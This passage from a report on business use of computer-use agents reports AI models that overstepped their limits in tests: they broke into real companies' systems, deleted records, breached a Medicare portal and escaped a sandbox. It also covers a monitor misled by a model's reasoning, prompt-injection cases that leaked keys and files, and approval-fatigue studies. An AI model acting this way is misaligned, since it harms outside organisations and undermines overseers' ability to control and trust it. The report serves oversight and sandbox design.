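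The models acted through tool calls, requests that other software carries out, for between 10 and 34 hours per run. Their job was hacking, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released models. Their success at breaking in therefore reveals little about how a screen-controlling agent would handle invoices. Four models were involved:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
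- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated organizations' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs (Fortune, 2026) and found the first three incidents. Neither Anthropic nor the companies that Claude attacked had noticed them before.

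That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found the January incident about seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

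Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, its behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model carried it out much less often.

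Anthropic later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. The same caution applies to any log that contains an agent's reasoning. Suppose the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details and notes that the supplier asked for it. The note might be correct, but a clerk would need to check it against a separate record. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it into concluding that nothing real was at stake.

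In response, Anthropic added a classifier that monitors tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set requirements for outside testing firms and gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

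Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. This is a reasonable argument about hacking, but it is less reassuring about agents overstepping in general, since Haiku 4.5 sent its murder tip while doing routine tasks on web pages.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

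Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

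OpenAI's email described a flaw that let its model run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It breached the server through this software flaw, and there is no sign that it clicked through a signed-in account as a computer-use agent would.

The direct harm appears limited. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was slightly more guarded, saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). A headline in Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) described three other government systems as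 "potentially compromised", which does not confirm a breach.

The indirect effects were larger. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Much of the anger was about the delay, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

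### Why it took so long to find out

The dates for the police tip and the Medicare breach are precise enough to separate the time a developer took to find an incident from the time it took to tell anyone:

| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | July 18 | September 28, after 72 days | October 7, nine days later | 81 days |
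| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, within 54 days | September 10, at least 29 days later | 83 days |

Most of the delay in the police case came before Anthropic knew about the tip. OpenAI also took weeks to find its incident, then waited about another month before writing to Services Australia. Automated monitoring could help companies find incidents sooner, but they would still have to decide to report them, which is one reason the White House's demand for notification matters.

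In both cases the developer had a record of what its agent did, but nobody had looked at it among the enormous number of others. A business will have far fewer runs to review than OpenAI, though it may also have fewer reviewers and no program designed to search for strange behavior.

The organizations on the receiving end were no better placed to notice. The police website accepted the tip like any other form, and a finance system would treat an entry from the manufacturer's agent the same way, because the agent uses an authorized account. If the agent began copying one supplier's account number incorrectly and nobody noticed for 81 days, it would process about 11,000 invoices in that time, at the 50,000 a year assumed earlier. Only some would come from that supplier, but the manufacturer could have paid several of them to the wrong account before the supplier asked about the missing money.

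An agent's errors in a finance system would leave traces that people already look for. Suppliers complain when they aren't paid, and accountants compare the books with bank statements. The Philadelphia police had no similar reason to look for a false tip in their spam. Ordinary accounting checks might expose a wrong payment sooner than Anthropic found the tip, though probably not before the money was gone.

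### Have agents harmed businesses?

During tests, AI agents have broken into the systems of outside businesses and harmed them. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked lost records and control of its users' data, Mythos 5 entered a security company's database, and OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. None of these is a confirmed example of a company deploying a computer-use or browser agent in its own systems and suffering a loss.

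Such a loss could easily stay private. If the manufacturer's agent entered a duplicate invoice, the company would reverse the entry, ask for its money back and perhaps change the agent's instructions. It would have little reason to announce the mistake and might record it as a clerical error. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, searched millions or billions of their own runs and published some of what they found. AI laboratories therefore account for a much larger share of publicly known incidents than they would if every company searched and reported equally well.

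Prompt injection didn't cause these incidents, as far as the developers' accounts show. Anthropic found that the models in its hacking exercises were always trying to solve the task they had been given, and OpenAI's agent was still looking for data on medical spending when it reached the Medicare portal. These cases can't show how often criminals use injections against working agents. The weaknesses in real products behind PromptArmor's test are evidence that such attacks are possible outside a laboratory, but not that criminals have carried them out.

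A successful injection might also be hard to recognize afterward. If a hidden instruction in a PDF made the invoice agent change a bank account number, the finance system would record an ordinary edit by an authorized user. An investigator would need the original PDF and the agent's screenshots to tell whether the agent had been attacked or had misread a digit, and a company that hadn't kept them might never know it had been attacked.

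### Why the incidents give no rate

Estimating how often something like this happens requires knowing how many runs there were in which it could have happened and didn't. Nobody has published that number for agents in business use. The developers have released some totals for their tests, but estimates based on them vary widely.

One comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It ran Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on, as was then its standard practice, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts, the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The other totals come from Anthropic's searches for the four incidents described above, which together involved seven runs:

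| Runs with an incident | Runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 runs of one government exercise | About 1 in 5 |
| 6 | 141,006 hacking tests that Anthropic thought might have had internet access | About 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | About 1 in 69 million |

The first figure is high partly because it describes one model, one difficult exercise and an open connection to the internet. The last is low partly because Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of transcripts, including training runs and the logs of agents working under other agents. An initial scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts. A model with no route to an outside system can't break into one, so including its runs lowers the rate without making any agent safer.

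The numerators of these fractions are uncertain too. The government exercise counted any unsanctioned action that went beyond its scope, while Anthropic's broad search looked only for cases about as severe as the four it knew of, a threshold the police tip would not have met. Anthropic's first search had also missed a whole set of runs, so how much an empty result shows depends on the search's coverage and accuracy.

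The manufacturer can't use these rates to predict how many of its 50,000 invoices will go wrong. In the tests, models were asked to hack, often without safeguards, so the results are probably more alarming than those from office work would be. But the invoice agent would have a valid account in a finance system, which most of the tested models lacked, and could do damage there without breaking into anything.

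A single incident can disprove a claim that something won't happen. The police tip makes it unsafe to assume that an agent told to avoid destructive actions will recognize every action its user would object to. The Medicare breach makes it unsafe to assume that a harmless research question will lead only to harmless steps.

The delays also weaken the common reassurance that an agent has run for months without a known problem. On October 6, the Philadelphia police knew of no false tips from AI agents, though one had been in their records for 80 days.

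## Can a person approve every important step?

A company can have a person approve every invoice before a computer-use agent submits it, and all four vendors give developers some way to make the agent pause for approval. But the agent may not ask when it should, and people who see many requests start approving them almost automatically. Fewer, better-chosen pauses and automated review both help, though some of the evidence comes from agents that write code rather than control a screen.

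### How the pause works

The model, a separate safety check or a rule in the driver can flag an action as needing approval. The driver then holds the action until a person decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms have settled on much the same pattern, in which the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Some platforms also let the person change the action, so a clerk could correct an amount instead of rejecting the whole entry.

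Google uses a separate safety system. When it marks a click as `require_confirmation`, it includes a short explanation, which the driver should show to the user. If the user agrees, the driver performs the click and returns an acknowledgement along with the result. Seven policy categories can trigger a request:

- payments and other financial transactions
- changes to health, financial or government records
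- emails, chat messages and drafts
- new accounts on websites
- changes to files, including sharing and deleting them
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- terms of service and contracts

Google's system only requests a pause for the user's approval, and the customer's code has to implement it. In Google's sample code, the function that should consult the user prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a program that approves every request and reports that the user agreed.

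OpenAI lets developers attach a function, called `before_action` or `confirm` depending on the tool, that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The function can prompt a person for approval or apply a fixed rule, which works the same way however many times it is used. In one sample, where the agent makes a visitor badge, the function allows it only to type the name Mira into the name field and click the button.

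In Copilot Studio, the model itself triggers requests for human help. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the reviewer receives an Outlook email with a link to the run, a deadline and a box for the answer, which is "Yes" or "No" for a confirmation. The run pauses until the reviewer replies and stops if the deadline passes.

### Between the form and the "Submit" button

In the invoice job, the agent should pause for approval after filling in the finance system's form and before clicking "Submit". Google's sample instructions for agents also place the pause after all the information is on the screen but before the final, irreversible action. In OpenAI's booking demonstration, the agent fills in a reservation, asks for approval, submits it and then checks what the site saved.

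The agent should pause for approval once the form is complete, so that the clerk can compare it with the invoice. If the agent paused earlier, the clerk would be approving an entry that didn't exist yet. The approval request should also show the account number already on file for the supplier, because a fraudster's number looks normal in a completed form.

Google's sample instructions require confirmation at many other points, including signing in to an account, saving a file from the web, transferring user data between systems and revealing a bank account number. A manufacturer that adopted the whole list could get four or five confirmation requests for each invoice, most of them for steps that are part of the job.

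### Batches and changed pages

When one of Anthropic's models returns several actions in one response, it might select the last field, type the due date and click "Submit". If the driver asked for approval once per response and showed only the first action, a person who approved the harmless click on the field would also let the submission through. Anthropic therefore wants the check before each action. Developers can also limit the model to one action per turn, though this takes more rounds.

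If the clerk says no to an action, the driver should cancel the rest of the batch and report to the model that a person refused the action. A model that receives only a generic error may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try to submit the form another way.

The other problem is delay. Suppose the clerk takes two minutes to approve a click on "Submit", and in that time a banner appears at the top of the page and pushes everything down. The approved coordinates now point to a different button. The driver would still click there, because the model gave it a position rather than the name of a button.

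In a small exercise where the agent opens the details of a parcel pickup, OpenAI's sample code checks that the requested click falls inside the one control it allows. Immediately before clicking, it finds the control again and repeats the check, because "the page may have changed after approval". If the control has moved away from the approved position, the run stops. Google similarly instructs the agent to get the latest screen after the user confirms.

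The sample checks only where the button is. For an invoice, the driver should also check that the form still contains the amount and account number the clerk saw. This is fairly easy on a web page, where code can read the fields directly, but in a desktop program the driver may have only screenshots to compare.

### When the request never comes

When the model decides whether to pause for approval, the pauses are only as reliable as the model. Microsoft warns that "probabilistic model behavior" triggers its agent's requests for human input, so the agent may not ask when a person would want it to, or may ask unnecessarily. Customers should not treat these requests as a fail-safe or a way to enforce their own rules. For example, the manufacturer could tell its agent to ask before entering any invoice above $10,000, but could not count on it to do so. The agent might also ask for information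 it shouldn't have, so Microsoft tells reviewers never to reply with passwords or card numbers.

A rule in the driver is firmer because it can hold every click on "Submit", whether or not the model flags it as risky. Microsoft was developing a similar control in September 2026. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a switch that makes an agent wait for approval before it uses a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. But Copilot Studio treats computer use as a single tool, so the switch might pause the invoice job before the agent opens the supplier's portal, when there is nothing to check, and not before it submits the form.

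The request can also reach someone who can't judge it. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, only the person who built the computer-use tool receives the requests and can see the detailed logs. Microsoft also warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent did, and so can't properly verify the request. At the manufacturer, the email might go to a developer who has never heard of the supplier instead of the clerk who knows the supplier changed banks last month.

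Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Some reports involved both.

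### How often people say yes

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask developers for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that developers approved about 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

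Most commands are safe and approving them is correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is whether they notice a dangerous command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

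Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an accounts clerk may be more careful with money they are responsible for. On the other hand, one wrong digit in an account number is less obvious than the dangerous commands in the study.

### What people miss when they supervise a screen

Studies of agents that control a screen are smaller but have similar findings. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent whose interface shows its plan, its actions and a live view of the browser. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

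Participants still accepted wrong results. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed. So did five of ten attempts to list certain recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

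The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve more people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. So a tidy account of how the agent processed an invoice could be less useful to the clerk than the invoice itself.

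Each study had only 12 people, so the exact rates mean little. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 48 participants, that tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. The strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies reduced the number of problematic actions but did much less to help people intervene. People needed to recognize when a risky moment called for their judgment, and a stop button didn't ensure that they would.

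Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of agents on websites with deceptive designs, such as settings that assume the user's consent unless changed. The agents often failed to recognize these designs, or recognized them and carried on with the task. They avoided more of them when a person was watching, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. Current agents may need less help than these 2025 ones, but the demands on supervisors probably haven't changed as much.

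People also have trouble noticing when their own attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which interviewed or observed 12 people about their everyday use of AI, found that they often didn't notice their lapses in oversight. The manufacturer would learn little by asking its clerks whether they were still checking carefully. It could learn more by occasionally adding a wrong entry to the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, provided it removed the entry afterward.

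Even an attentive clerk can approve a series of harmless steps that add up to something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem and notes that someone approving actions one at a time can't see the pattern, and that reviewers with a full log can see it only if they are willing to piece it together. If the agent split one oversized invoice into two that each passed the purchase-order check, each request would look fine on its own.

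### Runs with nobody watching

Agents are appealing largely because they can work while people do something else. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. But they found the logs long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened.

The manufacturer's job starts early in the morning, perhaps before any clerk has arrived. If the agent pauses for approval at the first form, it will either wait for hours or reach a deadline and stop. A long wait makes the changed-page problem worse, because the finance system may sign the agent out before anyone answers.

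One solution is for the agent to save each invoice as a draft and move on to the next. When the clerks arrive at work, they can approve the drafts on the finance system's normal approval screen. The agent doesn't have to wait with a half-finished form open, and the clerks see the values the system stored rather than the agent's description of them. This works only if the agent's account lacks permission to approve drafts.

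### Fewer pauses or automated review

If constant requests cause fatigue, developers could have agents ask less often and at better moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model that places confirmation points where they should minimize the total time for a task, including redoing work after an error. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time than when users confirmed only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the new arrangement. This is good evidence for putting some checks partway through a long task, but it doesn't show that people caught more dangerous actions.

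People seem to think harder about some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans mostly because they want the work done differently, but they must at least be reading them. Most requests give them little to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical request in commercial products was a single line showing the raw command.

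Asking users for approval less often isn't enough by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance, including which actions the agent should ask about. Users saw fewer requests about actions that overstepped their task, but approved more of them. The "ask me" rules only postponed the decision to a moment when users tended to say yes. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that the agent carried out under these rules.

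Automated review removes most approval requests by having a second model or classifier judge each action. In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only to 89.6%.

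Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

As Willison points out, auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

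The evidence that a model can review clicks is weaker. In the study by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, a reviewing model received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and it prevented only two of 17 harmful completions. That reviewer was an older general-purpose model. Auto mode did far better in Anthropic's browser tests, though those measured prompt injection rather than accidents. Neither kind of reviewer can tell from a screenshot whether a supplier has really changed banks. Ordinary code can at least compare the account number with the one on file and send the invoice to a clerk if they differ.

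### The cost of approving 1,000 invoices a day

Take a larger company that receives 1,000 invoices a day, about five times the manufacturer's volume. The time its clerks spend on approvals is:

hours per day = number of checks × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

The table assumes a clerk costs $30 an hour and a year has 250 working days. The times per check are also assumptions.

| What the clerks check | Checks per day | Time per check | Hours per day | Cost per year |
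|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at each completed form | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 2.8 | $20,800 |
| Each form against its invoice | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 | $62,500 |
| Five separate actions per invoice | 5,000 | 10 seconds | 13.9 | $104,200 |
| Each form against the invoice, order and supplier record | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33.3 | $250,000 |
| Only the 5% that an automated check flags, in depth | 50 | 5 minutes | 4.2 | $31,250 |

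If entering an invoice by hand takes three minutes, the company needs 50 clerk hours a day without the agent, which cost $375,000 a year. Checking every form thoroughly would cost two-thirds as much, not including the price of the agent. Glancing at every form would save about 94% of the labor, but the clerk would reach the 50th request in just over eight minutes. In Anthropic's study, people who had seen 50 requests caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

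Checking only flagged invoices costs half as much as comparing every form with its invoice, and it gives the clerks time to look properly, but the result depends on the automated check. Suppose ten of the day's entries are wrong. If the check flags nine of them and the clerks catch eight of those nine, two wrong entries get through. A clerk who glanced at all 1,000 forms would have to catch eight of the ten to do as well.

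The company would also need to know how many errors the automated check was missing. Each day, clerks could examine a random 50 of the 950 unflagged invoices, spending two minutes on each. That would add about 1.7 hours a day, or $12,500 a year. If one of the 950 entries was wrong each day, the clerks would find a missed error about once every 19 working days.

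## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on and any files, accounts and networks the customer keeps outside the sandbox. It can't protect the finance system in the same way, because the agent has to sign in there to do its job. Even a perfectly isolated invoice agent could enter a false bill or, if its account had permission, pay one. To limit that damage, the manufacturer has to restrict the account, but restrictions that are too tight stop the agent from doing useful work.

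### Likelihood and damage

In describing how it contains Claude, Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as companies give agents more access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine.

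A simple formula combines the two:

expected loss per year = compromises per year × loss per compromise

The earlier example assumed 0.025 compromises a year. If the worst result of each is one false invoice for $8,400, the expected loss is $210 a year. If the agent can redirect a large supplier's payments, and $2 million goes out before anyone notices, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Using a model that is compromised one-tenth as often would cut that to $5,000, still far more than $210.

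A company can limit the damage by having people supervise the agent's actions or by restricting what the agent can reach, which is called containment. Containment matters most when the other defenses fail. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send secret login keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses work by detecting departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Only limits on the agent's files and outgoing network traffic would have stopped the keys from being sent.

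### The layers

The first layer is a separate machine, either a virtual machine or a container. A container has its own files and programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. One of OpenAI's sample containers can't reach outside sites or the host's network, and it discards its files when it stops. Microsoft offers pools of cloud virtual machines for customers who don't want to supply their own.

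A fresh browser profile keeps the agent out of other people's accounts. A profile stores passwords and cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in to a site, so an agent using a clerk's profile can get into the clerk's open accounts. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic suggests a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts. Google recommends starting each task from a clean state where possible. The customer also has to check anything the agent saves between sessions, because a malicious instruction in its stored notes would load again each time it starts.

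Network allow lists limit which sites the agent can use, but they vary in what they block. Microsoft's preview version stopped the agent from acting on an unlisted site, but the agent could still open it. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says that its site rules apply to a whole web address, not to individual pages. If the manufacturer allowed the finance system's invoice page, it would also allow the supplier records at the same address.

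Least privilege can separate those two pages, because the finance system checks what each account may do. If the agent's account can create drafts but not release payments, clicking "Release" will do nothing. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* advises using a dedicated low-privilege account when a task requires signing in. A dedicated account also lets the manufacturer see which entries the agent made and block the agent without locking out a clerk. This protection depends on the roles the finance system offers, though. An old system might have a single accounts-payable role that covers both entering and paying invoices.

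In Copilot Studio, the customer can store a password for a particular site or program, and the system enters it when a sign-in prompt appears. Microsoft says the model never sees the password. Anthropic's guide instead suggests that developers put the password in the prompt, where the model can read it. During the preview, Microsoft warned that stored passwords might not work in Java programs or in software running remotely through Citrix, both of which are common in older business systems. Hiding the password also doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has signed in.

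Time and spending limits stop a run that goes on too long. Google's sample program allows five rounds and OpenAI's allows 20, so the manufacturer would need to choose a number that suits its invoices. The sandbox should enforce the time limit itself. OpenAI says the 30-second timeout in one of its samples limits only how long the customer's program waits for a reply, so code in the sandbox could keep running. A cap on the size of an invoice belongs in the finance system, where the agent can't ignore it.

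Logs help people find and repair mistakes, but they don't prevent them. Google recommends recording the prompts, the screenshots, the safety system's responses, the actions the model suggested, and the actions the driver carried out. Anthropic notes that a log may show an injected action as an ordinary authorized request, so the manufacturer should keep the original PDFs too. The screenshots will contain suppliers' bank details, so the log also needs protection.

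### The invoice agent, one layer at a time

Suppose the manufacturer starts with a poor setup, running the agent on a clerk's own computer, in the clerk's browser, with an account that can enter invoices, edit supplier records and release payments. It then adds the layers in order, keeping each one as it adds the next.

| Layer added | Harm it limits | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The agent deletes the clerk's files, misuses the clerk's email and pays a criminal |
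| Separate machine | Damage to the clerk's computer | It pays a criminal and misuses other accounts open in the clerk's browser profile |
| Fresh browser profile | Misuse of the clerk's other accounts | It pays a criminal and sends suppliers' data to an unknown website |
| Network allow list | Contact with other sites | It changes suppliers' bank details and pays a criminal |
| Least-privilege account | Payments and changes to supplier records | It creates thousands of false drafts, and clerks release some of them |
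| Password hidden from the model | Theft of the password for later use | The same false drafts, but only while the agent is running |
| Time and spending limits | The number of bad entries and the cost of a run | One run's worth of false drafts, some of which clerks release |
| Logs | The time it takes to trace an error | A clerk releases a convincing false draft, and the money is gone before anyone checks the log |

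The first three layers protect the clerk's computer, the clerk's other accounts and the rest of the internet from the agent. Even with all three in place, the agent can still pay a criminal, because it is using a valid login on an approved site. The manufacturer can change that only by restricting the account.

But restricting the account isn't enough by itself either. An agent whose account can only create drafts could still delete files or read email if it runs on the clerk's own computer.

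### Hostile content on approved sites

An allow list restricts which sites an agent can visit, but an approved site can still contain material written by outsiders. The manufacturer has to put the supplier's portal on its list, for example, even though outsiders upload the PDFs there. Email services and shared document sites have the same problem. Anthropic therefore tells developers to treat everything a web page supplies as untrusted, and makes no exception for well-known sites.

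Data can also leak through approved sites. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant. Cowork's allow list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file led Claude to send a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter had checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic has since changed the filter to pass only requests that belong to the user's own session.

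It now describes an allow list as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a site approves everything the agent can do there. Once the portal is approved, the invoice agent can use its message box and upload button as well as its list of invoices. Some controls are more precise. OpenAI lets administrators set separate upload and download rules for each site, so the manufacturer could let the agent download invoices from the portal but not upload files. Anthropic's browser tool keeps file uploads off until the developer enables them. Neither setting would stop the agent from typing one supplier's prices into a message to another.

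### Why a sandbox needs testing

A sandbox works only if it is set up correctly. The models that broke into real companies during hacking tests, for example, had internet access because of a configuration error. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

The weak point is often a part the customer built. Anthropic reports that standard isolation software held up across its products, while a filter the company wrote itself failed in the Cowork case. The manufacturer's driver would also be new, custom-written code.

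Rules can also combine in unexpected ways. In OpenAI's administration tool, several policies can apply to one employee, and an administrator can set a policy to override those below it, including the company-wide one. An exception for the accounts department could therefore remove a restriction that the administrator thought covered everyone. Administrators can preview the result for a particular user before saving.

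To test the setup, the manufacturer could run a fixed script inside the sandbox that tries to open an unlisted site, read a file on the host computer and release a payment to a made-up supplier. All three attempts should fail, but entering a normal invoice should still work. A script is better than a model here because it repeats the same actions every time. OpenAI's booking demonstration has a similar rehearsal mode that uses scripted choices in a real browser. The manufacturer should repeat the test whenever it changes the driver, the account or the rules.

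A second round of tests should use the model itself, since it may try things the script's author never considered. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

### What isolation costs

An agent is useful because it has access to real accounts and data, and isolation works by removing that access. Anthropic's products differ in how much access they allow. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little damage but also can't open the user's files. Cowork is more useful because it can open folders that the user selects, but it could also ruin everything in them.

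Isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

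The invoice agent doesn't need access to the clerk's email or the rest of the company network, or permission to release payments, so the manufacturer can remove all three without affecting the job. Isolation can also save people work. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocked network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. But a sandbox still has to let the invoice agent read documents from outsiders and write to the finance system, because the agent can't enter invoices without doing both.

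### Ways to limit the remaining damage

The manufacturer can still choose what kind of access to give the agent. Its clerks spend about ten hours a day in total typing in roughly 200 invoices, at the three minutes per invoice assumed earlier.

With read-only access, the agent could compare invoices with the entries clerks have made and list any differences. It couldn't create a false entry or change a bank account. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a live system. But the clerks would still spend ten hours a day typing, so the manufacturer would get better checking without saving any labor. The agent could also leak what it reads if it had anywhere to send it.

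In a test copy of the finance system, the agent can do the whole job without its mistakes moving any money. However, the manufacturer has to build and update the copy, and the agent's work there doesn't pay any suppliers. If the copy contains real supplier records, a leak from it is as serious as a leak from the live system. Invented records avoid that problem but may lack the unusual cases that cause errors, such as an invoice in another country's number format. A good test result can also go out of date. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar outside tools on fake data first, but warns that a tool hosted by someone else can change after the customer has approved it. A supplier could likewise redesign its portal after the test.

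If the agent only drafts and clerks check and release its work, most of the time savings remain. At 30 seconds per invoice, checking takes about 1.7 hours a day instead of ten. The manufacturer then depends on the clerks' attention, and the agent's account must still lack permission to release anything.

Reversible transactions let the agent finish the job and give people time to undo it. Anthropic offers a version of this for files in Cowork, where a user can let Claude read and write in a folder but not delete anything. The agent could still overwrite a file, so the user would need backups. Since a payment may be impossible to recover, the manufacturer could hold each one for three days before sending it, though this would help only if someone found the error in that time. Suppliers would also wait longer for their money, and the manufacturer might lose some early-payment discounts.

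## When is a computer-use agent ready for live business use?

Whether a computer-use agent is ready for live use depends far more on the task than on the product's release label. A company can reasonably use one now to test its own website. It can also have one enter invoices as drafts, once it has measured how often the agent gets them wrong. It shouldn't yet let the agent release payments, because removing the clerk's review would save the manufacturer about $12,500 a year but put much more at risk.

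### What general availability added

When Microsoft made computer use generally available in Copilot Studio in May 2026, customers outside the United States gained the most. The table compares the features in Lazrek's announcement with those in the preview.

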